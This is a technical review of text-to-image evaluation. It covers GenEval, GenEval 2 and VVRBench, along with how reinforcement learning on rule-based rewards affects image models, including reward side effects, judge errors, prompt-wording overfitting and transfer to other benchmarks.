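An experiment without any training makes it more plausible that a near-perfect score reflects images that match their prompts. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) reports results for FLUX.2-Klein-9B, an openly available generator that scores 0.85 on GenEval with one attempt per prompt. The score rose to 0.96 when the generator made many candidates, using up to 32 image runs per prompt, and a vision-language model chose among them without using GenEval's detector. So a generator can already produce images that pass at this rate, and a separate model that checks whether images match the prompt tends to select them.

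### A check of the pictures that GenEval failed

Mun and colleagues also examined the pictures the detector rejected. Their system, EPIC, leaves the image model unchanged. It turns the prompt into a list of requirements, checks each picture against the list with its own vision tools, and edits the picture or draws a new one until the checks pass or the budget runs out. EPIC scored 0.90 on GenEval, and 227 of its pictures failed. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, judged those 227 and accepted 190 (84%).

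| Task | Failed by GenEval | Accepted by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 3 | 3 |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 |
| Position | 36 | 32 |
| Counting | 41 | 35 |
| Colors | 41 | 29 |
| Attribute binding | 90 | 75 |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence against the detector because those tasks only test whether the objects are present, and GPT-5.5 found them in all 19 pictures. Colour is more open to reasonable disagreement. For example, GenEval's software classified the apple as pink in one picture that should have shown a red apple.

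Mun and colleagues checked only the pictures that GenEval failed, so they caution that 84% isn't the rate at which it rejects correct pictures. Their figures still give an upper limit on the share of correct pictures it accepts. GenEval passed 1,985 of 2,212 pictures (four for each of 553 prompts). If all those passes were deserved and GPT-5.5 was right that 190 of the failed pictures were correct, GenEval accepted 1,985 of 2,175 correct pictures, or 91%. Any undeserved pass would lower that figure. The limit is close to those for Bagel and Qwen-Image in the human audit, but it is weaker evidence because GPT-5.5 may be a lenient judge and no person checked its verdicts.

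*UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch for Qwen-Image-2512, an update of Qwen-Image. The model scored 0.747 on GenEval, while a Gemini model acting as judge passed 95.3% of the individual requirements. GenEval's score is stricter because a picture passes only if everything in it is right. But if each picture had three requirements and each were met 95.3% of the time, independently of the others, about 87% of the pictures would pass, which is still 12 points above the GenEval score.

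### How GenEval 2 works

Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2 to be harder for image models and easier to judge reliably. Its 800 prompts, again made from templates, draw on 40 kinds of object (half outside COCO), 18 colours, materials and patterns, the numbers two to seven, six positions, and three actions: chasing, playing with and jumping over.

The main change is prompt length, measured in elements. Each object, attribute, number and relation counts as one element. Prompts have three to ten elements, with 100 prompts at each length. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. One of the longest prompts, with ten, asks for seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants.

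A scoring method called Soft-TIFA replaces the detector. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers one question about each element, such as "How many bicycles are in the image?", and the score uses the probability $q_i$ that it gives to the right answer. There are two ways to average over a picture's $N$ elements:

$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \qquad\qquad \text{GM} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} q_i\Big)^{1/N}$$

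The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates the share of elements that are right. The geometric mean (GM) is meant to track whether the whole picture is right, because one very low probability pulls it down. In Kamath and colleagues' example, Flux.1-dev drew the wrong number of bicycles and of cows. Both counts got a probability close to zero and the other five elements got 0.99 each, so the AM is 0.71 and the GM is 0.01.

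To test how well Soft-TIFA GM matches human judgment, annotators marked every element in the eight models' pictures for half of the benchmark. Agreement was measured as the chance that a picture people accept scores higher than one they reject. Soft-TIFA GM reached 94.5%, a modest advantage over VQAScore (92.4%), which asks a single question about the whole prompt, and TIFA (91.6%), an earlier method that counts right and wrong answers without using probabilities. Soft-TIFA also held up better than VQAScore when an older vision-language model judged pictures from newer image models, although Kamath and colleagues warn that it may drift from human judgment too.

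A metric can agree well with people on which pictures are better and still give scores that are too high. Gemini's GM was 44.6, but people accepted only 31.0% of its pictures. Part of the reason is that a single mistake in a long prompt lowers the GM without bringing it close to zero. If nine elements get 0.99 and the tenth gets 0.01, the GM is 0.63, while a person who requires every element would give the picture zero.

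Soft-TIFA, by contrast, scores actions too low. People accepted 65.0% of the actions drawn by Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini, but Soft-TIFA gave those actions a score of 31.4. The judge-error formula applies here as it did to GenEval, so even a flawless model would probably lose points on prompts about actions such as chasing and jumping.

When GenEval 2 was released, the best model by human judgment, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, got 35.8% of whole pictures and 85.3% of individual elements right. If a model gets each element right 85.3% of the time and the errors are independent, it should complete about 62% of the three-element prompts, 20% of the ten-element ones, and 38% of all prompts. GenEval 2 is therefore hard mostly because each added element is another chance for an error. Models were weakest at counting, positions and actions, while the best ones almost never drew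 the wrong kind of object.

### Scores in late 2026

GenEval 2 has lost much of its headroom in under a year. *GenDAG* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored current systems under the same protocol, using the GM on a scale of 0 to 100.

| System | GenEval 2 score |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 15.0 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 with its official prompt rewriting | 55.2 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 59.7 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 81.0 |
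| GenDAG with Qwen-Image-2.1 | 79.5 |
| GenDAG with GPT-Image-2 | 84.1 |

GenDAG is an agent that plans the work for each prompt, looks up missing facts, checks the picture and redraws it if something is wrong. The fair comparison for GPT-Image-2's 81.0 is Gemini's 44.6 at release, because the 35.8% was scored by people using a stricter rule.

The top two rows show how much a score can depend on the wording of the prompt. Rewriting the prompt nearly quadrupled the score of Qwen-Image-2.1. Without rewriting, it did worse than the original Qwen-Image, which had scored 33.8. Its developers presumably expect users to send it expanded prompts, so a low score on a short prompt may be a poor measure of what the model can draw.

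The highest score in this group of papers is 84.3, from an agent in Wang, Zhao and colleagues' *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026). The agent also scored 98.4% on the original GenEval. But it was trained on a reward that included Soft-TIFA, gets feedback from the same kind of check while it works, and submits whichever of its pictures has the highest GM, so its 84.3 is open to the same doubt as a GenEval score from a model trained on GenEval. Its weakest skill by far was actions, at 53.9, while the other four were all above 90. Some of that shortfall may be due to the judge's strictness. One precaution is to add a second judge. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports the official score alongside one from a different vision-language model, InternVL3.5-38B, which answers the same GenEval 2 questions.

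Even a large, genuine gain on GenEval 2 may not show up in other tests. EPIC raised FLUX.2-Klein-9B's score from 34.2 to 71.5. Mun and colleagues then showed volunteers unlabeled pairs of pictures for the 200 DrawBench prompts, one from EPIC and one from a single run of the same generator. With ties counted as half, the volunteers preferred EPIC's picture 51% of the time for quality and 54% for its match to the prompt. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from an even split.

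## What does a model learn when a rule sets its reward?

The model learns whatever makes its pictures pass the check, which can include habits the rule doesn't cover. Three separate faults can turn this into benchmark overfitting. The rule may omit properties that people care about, such as lighting, but an extra reward can cover them. The software that applies the rule may misread the picture, though a better judge can reduce these errors. The training prompts may be so alike that the model learns their wording along with the task, which more varied prompts can make less likely. Each remedy does little about the other two faults.

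### How a rule changes what it doesn't mark

A rule that checks only objects can give full reward to pictures with very different lighting and backgrounds. Training on that rule can still change the lighting and backgrounds the model produces, because GRPO reinforces or discourages whole pictures.

Suppose a model makes eight pictures for the prompt "two dogs", and four of them pass. Three of the passing pictures have a plain background, but only one of the failing pictures does, perhaps because the detector finds dogs more easily on an empty lawn. Because half the group passes, each pass has an advantage of 1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. The advantages add up to 3 − 1 = 2 for pictures with plain backgrounds and 1 − 3 = −2 for those with busy ones, so training makes plain backgrounds more common.

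Once the model has mastered the prompt, nothing in the reward brings the busy backgrounds back, because GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every picture passes. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026), a paper on language models, gives the probability of such a group. With a pass-or-fail reward, a chance $p$ of passing and $G$ outputs per prompt, it is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

where the second term covers groups in which every output fails. For groups of 24, as in Flow-GRPO, almost no group is uniform at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.95$ about 29% are, and at $p = 0.99$ about 79%.

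The remaining signal comes from rare failures and can be strong. If 23 of 24 pictures pass, the failing one has an advantage of −4.8 and the others have 0.2 each. Training then strongly discourages everything that distinguishes the failing picture from the rest, even if the picture was correct and the detector misread it.

Some methods avoid wasted groups. DAPO, described in *RubricRL* (2025), discards prompts whose outputs all pass or all fail. *Expand and Prune* (2025) keeps the pictures in each group whose rewards differ most, and found that this smaller set trained an image generator better than the full group. These methods save computation, but they choose prompts and pictures by the same reward, so they add no information about lighting or composition. Only a KL penalty or a second reward can keep the properties that the rule doesn't score from changing.

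### Janus-Pro under four rewards

Hong and colleagues looked for such side effects in Janus-Pro, a model that builds a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise. They trained it separately with four rewards:

- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are there
- a learned alignment reward, from a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
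- HPS, a preference reward
- HPS and the detector together

Each run lasted about 3,000 steps and was tracked with eight automatic measures. In the smaller version of Janus-Pro, which has about a billion parameters, the detector and alignment rewards steadily raised their own scores, while three measures of quality (HPS, the Aesthetic score and DeQA) fell. Training on HPS raised HPS and the Aesthetic score but lowered the measures of correct content, and that run began to collapse soon after step 1,200. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward showed no consistent rise under any reward. The mixture of rewards gave steadier, more moderate gains. In the larger 7B version, the detector reward did not improve the three quality measures.

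The pictures changed in ways that fit the rewards. Models trained on the detector or the alignment reward drew simpler scenes around the requested object, like the plain backgrounds in the example above. Training on HPS produced oversaturated colours. With all four rewards, the model also drew malformed things, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

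To find out why training didn't remove these flaws, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair had the same prompt, but one was clean and the other visibly malformed. A reward model got 1 point for scoring the clean picture higher, half a point for a tie and nothing for scoring the malformed one higher.

| Reward model | Clean picture higher | Tie | Malformed picture higher | Accuracy |
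|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (Grounding DINO) | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| Learned alignment reward | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

The detector and HPS have similar accuracies for different reasons. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 71% of the pairs and scored the clean one higher in 46 of the other 59. The flaw usually doesn't change the detector's score, so training on that score doesn't reward removing it. HPS always scored one picture higher, but it was the clean one only slightly more often than chance, so training on HPS will often reinforce the malformed picture. For "a photo of a bird above a scissors", the detector gave both pictures the maximum score and HPS scored the malformed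 one higher.

The last row is Hong and colleagues' remedy. ArtifactReward asks an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains unrealistic flaws, and uses the probabilities of its two possible answers:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

Software repeatedly rewrote the question put to the vision-language model and kept the versions that best separated clean from flawed pictures, using only about 200 labelled examples. The model itself was not retrained. The question began as a single line about unrealistic artifacts. The final version lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The accuracy of 0.80 may be slightly inflated, since the question was tuned on the same kind of pictures it was tested on.

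Hong and colleagues then repeated each training run with ArtifactReward added. They tested the resulting models on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge of the world. For example, the prompt "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o scores each picture, with a weight of 70% for consistency with the prompt, 20% for realism and 10% for aesthetics.

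| Training reward | 1B model | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.278 | – | 0.469 | – |
| Detector | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.469 | 0.494 |
| Learned alignment reward | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.380 | 0.451 | 0.488 |
| HPS and detector | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.516 | 0.523 |

ArtifactReward raised the score in every case. Most of the improvement was in realism, which rose from 0.41 to 0.56 for the 1B detector run. When it was combined with HPS, however, the aesthetics score fell from 0.61 to 0.55, probably because the colours became less vivid. All these scores depend on GPT-4o's judgments, and people might not see the same improvement.

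The table also contains evidence against a simple reward-hacking explanation. Training on the detector alone raised the 1B model's score from 0.278 to 0.329, which is 63% of the gain from training on HPS. Consistency, realism and aesthetics all improved, even though quality measures fell during training. This conflict suggests that the measured effect on quality depends a good deal on the prompts and the judge. The 7B model gained nothing overall, because a fall in realism from 0.55 to 0.52 offset a small rise in consistency. Perhaps the 1B model often failed to draw its subject recognisably, so practice at drawing detectable objects improved its images in other ways too, while the 7B model had less to gain.

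When properties that a reward doesn't score get worse, some of the damage that papers attribute to the reward may come from unstable training. In *MAR-GRPO*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, NOVA, with HPS as the reward. With ordinary GRPO, its ImageReward score fell from 0.44 to 0.38. When they stabilized training, partly by freezing the component that draws fine detail, the same reward raised the score to 0.64 instead.

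Even so, a GenEval reward seems to simplify pictures from flow models as well. *GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Flux.1-dev on this reward with Flow-GRPO. The pictures had lost most of their detail by the time the GenEval score reached 0.85, and they were close to flat drawings by 0.89. UnifiedReward's style rating fell from 3.24 to 3.09 on a five-point scale, while its rating for matching the prompt rose from 3.30 to 3.45. GenEval prompts specify objects but not the rest of the scene, so a flat drawing can still match them. Measuring how well pictures match these prompts therefore can't detect the loss of detail.

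### Oversized and malformed lettering

Rewards for readable text cause the clearest documented distortions, partly because they don't penalize large letters. When Wang and colleagues trained Flux.1-dev on such a reward, the lettering grew until it crowded out the scene. In one case, a map became a giant banner and lost all its details.

The GDRO paper also reports a study in which 21 people saw pictures for 20 prompts and chose the best of four versions on three questions. The versions were the original model, two stages of Flow-GRPO training, and the result of GDRO, the paper's own method. People could also call a tie between the trained versions. The table gives each version's share of the votes.

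| Version | Text reader's score | Most accurate text | Best match to prompt | Best quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Flux.1-dev | 0.58 | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier stage | 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, later stage | 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie between trained versions | – | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

The version with the highest reward got the fewest votes for quality. The two Flow-GRPO versions may have split votes because their images look alike, but even their combined 26% is less than the original model's 33%. The study is small and comes from a paper that promotes a rival method, so the exact shares deserve some caution.

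More surprisingly, most people saw no difference in accuracy between the trained versions, although the text reader scored one at 0.95 and the others at 0.87. In one example from the paper, GDRO drew the correct words at a slant, which people could read, but the text reader gave them 0.50. Flow-GRPO drew the words larger and upright and got 1.0. So part of the rise from 0.87 to 0.95 probably came from lettering that the software reads more easily, with little gain in accuracy that people would notice.

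Oversized lettering thus has two causes. The text reader has trouble with small or slanted words, so the model can earn more reward by enlarging them, and the rule doesn't penalize the space they take up. A perfect text reader would remove the first cause, but the rule would still give full marks to a poster that consisted entirely of its title.

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a second human study that found similar damage. Twelve expert evaluators compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 before and after Flow-GRPO training on the text reward, and they rated the trained model lower for both aesthetics and quality. The run seems to have had no KL penalty, which probably made the damage worse.

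Mao and colleagues then trained another model on a weighted sum of the text reward and similarity to reference images they had made with a stronger generator. Both trained models reached a reading accuracy of 0.91, but the evaluators preferred the new model's aesthetics in 85.3% of comparisons. The text score evidently leaves much about an image undetermined, since two models can tie on it and produce images that look so different to people.

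Text readers can also score flawed lettering too highly. They are built to recover words from imperfect images, so they tend to "correct" malformed letters. If the K on a sign that should read "BANK" lacks a stroke, the software may still read a K and give full marks. *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well existing software detects such flaws in generated pictures. Three specialist text readers detected none of the malformed English lettering, and GPT-5 detected only 15% of it.

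TextPecker, their replacement, is a vision-language model that they fine-tuned on pictures with each malformed character marked. The marks came from annotators and from software that deleted, swapped or added strokes in Chinese characters. Its reward gives equal weight to correct words and well-formed letters:

$$R = 0.5\,S_E + 0.5\,S_Q, \qquad S_Q = \text{clip}\left(1 - 5\,\frac{N_a}{N_P},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

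Here $S_E$ measures how closely the words match the prompt, $N_a$ is the number of malformed characters, and $N_P$ is the total number of characters. The factor of 5 penalizes even rare flaws heavily, so one malformed character in twenty lowers $S_Q$ to 0.75.

Training on TextPecker, the better evaluator, helped less than the failures of the older evaluators might suggest. Training Flux.1-dev on the ordinary text reward raised letter quality from 0.672 to 0.976, and training on TextPecker raised it to 0.988. The ordinary reward produced 96% of TextPecker's improvement, even though TextPecker supplied these scores, which should favour the model trained on it. The difference was larger for correct words, where the score rose from 0.336 to 0.602 with the ordinary reward and to 0.719 with TextPecker. A model can evidently still learn a lot from a reward with a known blind spot, perhaps because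 as it learns to spell legibly, it also learns to form letters properly.

A related weakness is that one score for the whole picture hides differences between its parts. If one word is misspelt, GRPO also discourages the correct words and the sky behind them. *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* (2026) assigns credit to each piece of text separately, so training should change the rest of the picture less.

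### Rephrased prompts

GenEval's training prompts all follow a few templates, so a model may learn to respond better to "a photo of a…" than to other wordings of the same request. *PromptRL* tested this by having a language model, Qwen2.5-VL, rephrase the benchmark's prompts without changing their meaning.

| Model | GenEval, original wording | GenEval, rephrased | Lead over SD3, original wording | Lead over SD3, rephrased |
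|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3, before reinforcement learning | 0.58 | 0.63 | – | – |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Rephrasing the prompts helped SD3, the untrained model, and hurt both trained models. Since SD3 improved, the new prompts can't simply have been harder or garbled. About half of each trained model's lead over SD3 remained, so the paper goes too far in concluding that these models memorise superficial features of the wording instead of understanding the underlying concepts. Rephrasing had less effect after training on text, with reading accuracy falling only from 0.89 to 0.86 for both models.

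PromptRL's remedy is to vary the wording of prompts during training and let a language model learn which wordings work. For each prompt, Flux.1-dev makes eight pictures, two from the original wording and six from the language model's rewrites. The usual reward scores all eight. The image generator learns from every picture, while the language model learns only from the six made from its rewrites. A rewrite that leads to higher-scoring pictures than the others in the group becomes more likely.

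The variety also gives GRPO more to compare, because pictures that differ more are less likely to all get the same reward. In the paper's examples, pictures that Flux.1-dev made from one prompt had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Rewriting the prompt lowered Flux.1-dev's similarity to 0.84 or 0.85. PromptRL needed about half as many training pictures as Flow-GRPO to reach a similar GenEval score.

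The system scored 0.97 on GenEval with its learned rewriting. Without rewriting, the same image generator scored 0.94 on the original prompts, but this depended on keeping enough of those prompts in training. The score without rewriting was 0.83 when each training group included no original prompts and 0.77 when it included one. The single original usually scored lower than the rewritten versions, so training kept discouraging the pictures it produced. With two or more originals, training could also compare pictures from the original wording with each other.

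PromptRL makes the system less dependent on one template but newly dependent on its own rewriter. When the researchers replaced that rewriter with another language model, Qwen-3, the GenEval score fell from 0.97 to 0.88, nearly as large a drop as Flow-GRPO's. They consider this acceptable because they intend people to use the rewriter and generator together. A designer who writes their own long prompts might still get worse results from the generator than the 0.97 score suggests.

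The rewriter also helps image models that never trained with it. It raised SD3's GenEval score from 0.58 to 0.77, and a rewriter trained specifically for SD3 raised it to 0.83, a gain of 0.25 without any change to the image model. Better wording may bring out skill that the model already had, as it did in the human audit of GenEval. But these rewriters learned from GenEval's detector, so they may also have learned to write prompts for pictures that are easy to detect.

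Varying the wording of prompts doesn't make up for an incomplete rule, because the detector still doesn't measure lighting. PromptRL's headline scores of 0.97 on GenEval, 0.98 on text and 24.05 on PickScore come from three separately trained systems, so we can't tell from them what the GenEval training did to the look of the pictures. PromptRL also trained one system on all three rewards. It tagged each training prompt with a single reward and compared scores only within that reward, which avoided weighing object counts against preference scores.

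| Training | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate system for each reward | 0.97 | 0.98 | 24.05 |
| One system for all three rewards | 0.93 | 0.96 | 23.94 |

The combined system lost 0.04 on GenEval and very little on the other two scores. Accurate objects, readable text and a high preference score are evidently largely compatible, but a model trained on GenEval's rule alone is not rewarded for combining them. All three scores are on rewards used in training, though, so they don't show whether people would prefer the combined system's pictures.

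## Which gains carry over to other prompts?

Gains in placing and counting objects carry over best. A model that learned both skills from GenEval's rule also improved at them on another benchmark with different prompts and judges. The same base model also improved at both after training only on coloured circles, squares and triangles. Texture, shading and general attractiveness improved less reliably, and in one study GenEval training made the model worse on every outside test.

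### New objects, larger numbers and another benchmark

Liu and colleagues ran three transfer tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In the first, they trained the model on prompts naming 60 kinds of object and tested it on 20 other kinds. The last column shows their main run on the standard benchmark, for comparison.

| GenEval task | 20 new kinds of object | Standard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.96 → 1.00 | 0.98 → 1.00 |
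| Two objects | 0.73 → 0.94 | 0.78 → 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.53 → 0.86 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Colors | 0.87 → 0.97 | 0.81 → 0.92 |
| Position | 0.26 → 0.84 | 0.24 → 0.99 |
| Attribute binding | 0.47 → 0.77 | 0.52 → 0.86 |
| Overall | 0.64 → 0.90 | 0.63 → 0.95 |

The gains in position and counting were about three quarters as large with new objects as on the standard benchmark, so the model must have learned more than how to arrange specific objects.

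In the second test, the model trained on prompts for two, three or four objects, then received prompts for five or six. It drew the right number 48% of the time, up from 13% before training.

Both tests kept GenEval's templates and detector, so scores on new objects could improve even if training had mainly taught the model to draw things in a way that makes them easy to detect. The third test is the most informative. It uses T2I-CompBench++, which has different objects, relations and wording, and whose recommended judges include another object detector, UniDet, for position and counting. Liu and colleagues tested the model from their main GenEval run on this benchmark without further training.

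| T2I-CompBench++ category | Before | After GenEval training |
|---|---|---|
| 2D position | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| 3D position | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| Counting | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 |
| Color | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Other relations | 0.315 | 0.320 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |

The 2D position score nearly doubled, and the counting score rose by 14%. The 3D position score also improved, although GenEval has no prompts about one object being in front of another. The texture score fell slightly, which fits the loss of detail in other models trained on GenEval.

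A high score on GenEval's position task evidently doesn't guarantee a high score elsewhere. Liu and colleagues list Janus-Pro-7B at 0.79 on that task but only 0.157 for 2D position on T2I-CompBench++. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, before reinforcement learning, scores far lower on the first (0.24) but much higher on the second (0.285), though the settings may have differed between models. The case for real skill depends on the same model improving on both.

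### How the shape tasks work

Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test in September 2026, because their training shared neither prompts nor a detector with GenEval. A typical task is to draw a purple circle below a yellow square on a plain pale pink background, and the pixel-checking code described earlier grades the picture.

Combining requirements at random can produce a task that no picture satisfies. If A must contain B, B must contain C, and C must contain A, a picture can meet any two of these requirements but not all three. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from a finished scene. Their software places coloured shapes, lists the statements that are true of the result, picks some of them and uses fixed phrases to turn those into a prompt. The scene itself is therefore always a correct picture for the prompt. The software then keeps a task only if the checking code accepts a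 drawing of the scene and rejects the same drawing when one requirement changes.

There are 46 types of requirement. They cover colour and shape, exact numbers, comparisons such as "twice as many", positions, relative sizes, and whether shapes touch or contain each other. For each one the code returns a pass or fail and also a partial score. For "below", the partial score is

$$q = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ \delta/m)\big)$$

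where $\delta$ is how far the circle's centre lies below the square's and $m$ is the required margin. With a margin of 24 pixels, a circle 18 pixels lower fails but gets a partial score of 0.75.

On the benchmark, a picture passes only if it meets every requirement. The training reward is more forgiving. It adds up the partial scores with fixed weights, then multiplies the total by penalties that stop the model from mastering one easy requirement and neglecting the rest. One of these penalties is

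$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{n_{\text{extra}}}{N}\right)$$

where $n_{\text{extra}}$ is the number of coloured objects nobody asked for and $N$ is the number requested. If a prompt asks for four shapes and the picture has one extra, the reward falls by a quarter.

Even when code gives the same answer every time, its answers can still differ from people's judgments of what counts as orange, or as touching. Li and colleagues used 3,947 human decisions to set the boundaries for such terms. In an audit of generated pictures, the code matched 454 of 508 clear human judgments, or 89%. It matched 481, or 95%, after they adjusted it using the same audit, so the second figure is probably slightly too high. Unlike the human audit of GenEval, this one included pictures from models trained on earlier versions of the reward.

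Li and colleagues measure difficulty with a complexity score. The colour, shape and count of a group of $n$ objects each add $1+\log_2 n$, and most relations add $1+\log_2 N_r$, where $N_r$ is the number of objects involved. The purple circle and yellow square add 3 points each and "below" adds 2, for a total of 8.

| Set | Use | Tasks | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VVR-Easy | Training | 100,000 | Up to 20 |
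| VVR-Matched | Training | 100,000 | Same spread as VVRBench |
| VVRBench | Testing | 10,000 | 3–48 |
| VVRBench-Fast | Testing commercial models cheaply | 820 | 3–44 |
| VVRBench-Challenge | Separating the strongest models | 720 | 45–80 |

Each VVR-Easy task has at most one kind of requirement beyond the colours, shapes and numbers. Li and colleagues removed any training task that also appeared in the tests. They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO for 3,000 updates, using 32 prompts per update and 24 pictures per prompt. They gave the KL penalty the same weight as in Flow-GRPO's GenEval run.

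### From easy shapes to hard ones

Accuracy on VVRBench rose from 2.8% to 28.3% with VVR-Easy and to 46.6% with VVR-Matched. Both scores are higher than the 19.2% achieved by FLUX.2-dev, a newer model and the best open one tested. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 solved 86.9%. The trained model is probably not a better image generator overall than FLUX.2-dev, so VVRBench scores call for the same caution as GenEval scores from models trained on GenEval.

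Training on easy tasks carried over only partly to harder ones. In the top complexity range (31 to 48), VVR-Easy raised the average partial score for counting from 0.61 to 0.87, but the share of pictures with every count right rose only from 2% to 15%. With VVR-Matched, the figures were 0.97 and 48%. Easy tasks made the model more reliable on each requirement, but a picture with many requirements needs near-perfect reliability on all of them, and training on crowded scenes helped most with that.

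### The effect on prompts about real things

Li and colleagues tested the trained models on ten measures unrelated to coloured shapes. The ImageReward, HPSv3, CLIPScore, Aesthetic and UnifiedReward figures are averages over four sets of prompts, including DrawBench. CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

| Measure | Original model | VVR-Easy | VVR-Matched | GenEval 2 reward | Text reward |
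|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VVRBench | 0.028 | 0.283 | 0.466 | 0.039 | 0.036 |
| GenEval | 0.616 | 0.729 | 0.709 | 0.688 | 0.625 |
| GenEval 2 | 0.237 | 0.268 | 0.360 | 0.454 | 0.225 |
| Text accuracy (OCR) | 0.476 | 0.587 | 0.536 | 0.501 | 0.962 |
| ImageReward | 0.929 | 1.114 | 1.109 | 1.110 | 0.994 |
| PickScore | 0.841 | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.848 | 0.844 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.300 | 0.294 | 0.291 | 0.297 | 0.290 |
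| HPSv3 | 7.689 | 8.275 | 7.997 | 8.289 | 7.601 |
| CLIPScore | 0.956 | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.974 | 0.960 |
| Aesthetic | 5.517 | 5.483 | 5.472 | 5.523 | 5.477 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.636 | 0.641 | 0.636 | 0.635 | 0.633 |

Shape training with VVR-Easy raised the GenEval score by 0.113, about a third of what Flow-GRPO gained by training on GenEval directly. The shape training didn't use GenEval's templates, and its reward didn't depend on GenEval's detector. The gain therefore most likely reflects improved skill, although objects in tidier pictures may also be easier to detect.

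The model trained on VVR-Easy scored higher on GenEval than the one trained on the GenEval 2 reward, even though the GenEval 2 prompts name real objects. Its lead came mainly from position (0.150 higher) and counting (0.103 higher). It also scored 0.025 higher on assigning colours to the right objects, and the two models were about equal on the remaining tasks.

VVR-Matched produced a gain of 0.123 on GenEval 2, or 57% of the gain from training on GenEval 2 itself. GenEval 2's long prompts combine many requirements, as the harder shape tasks do. But Li and colleagues used only 80 held-out GenEval 2 prompts, so the 57% figure is uncertain, and VVR-Easy's gain of 0.031 could be due to chance.

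Text accuracy rose from 0.476 to 0.587, which is odd because the shape tasks contain no letters. Perhaps the model learned from the penalty for unrequested objects to draw less clutter, which would make words easier to read. The harder shape tasks improved text accuracy less, so practice at combining requirements doesn't seem to be the reason.

Two of the ten measures fell slightly with VVR-Easy: HPSv2.1 by 0.006 and the Aesthetic score by 0.034. One of the paper's examples may show why. For a DrawBench prompt, the model drew a vase as a flat shape with no shading, much like the shapes it was trained on.

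All the small differences from the original model are somewhat uncertain. Li and colleagues report no margins of error for those comparisons, and on most measures the original model's pictures came from a different random seed.

### What people preferred

Three annotators compared pictures from the original model and the VVR-Easy model without knowing which was which. They saw the prompt and chose the picture they preferred or called a tie, which counted as half a win. The table gives the VVR-Easy model's win rate on each set of 40 prompts.

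| Source of prompts | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shape tasks | 93.3% | 86.7–98.3% |
| GenEval 2 | 78.8% | 67.5–88.8% |
| DrawBench | 75.0% | 65.4–84.2% |
| Text | 69.6% | 58.3–80.4% |
| GenEval | 62.9% | 50.4–75.0% |
| All except shape tasks | 71.6% | 65.9–77.1% |

This is the best evidence that a checkable reward can produce pictures people prefer. Each annotator favoured the trained model in every set. When two annotators both picked a winner, they agreed 84% of the time.

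The annotators' single question doesn't separate accuracy from looks, though. Three quarters of the 160 prompts without shape tasks came from benchmarks that test objects or lettering, where annotators may reject the prettier picture because it has a wrong count or a garbled word. This objection applies less to the DrawBench result, which was just as strong.

People also saw a bigger difference than the automatic measures suggested. By the rough conversion used earlier for Flow-GRPO, a rise of 0.185 in ImageReward corresponds to people preferring the new picture about 55% of the time. Flow-GRPO's GenEval-trained model gained 0.16 on DrawBench, so people might have liked its pictures more than that small gain implies, but nobody has reported a human comparison for it.

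Whether gains carry over probably depends partly on the starting model. EPIC's large gain on GenEval 2 barely changed volunteers' preferences on DrawBench, but its generator scored 0.85 on GenEval even without EPIC, compared with 0.616 for the starting model here. A weaker model makes more of the obvious mistakes that this kind of training fixes.

### Text as the exception

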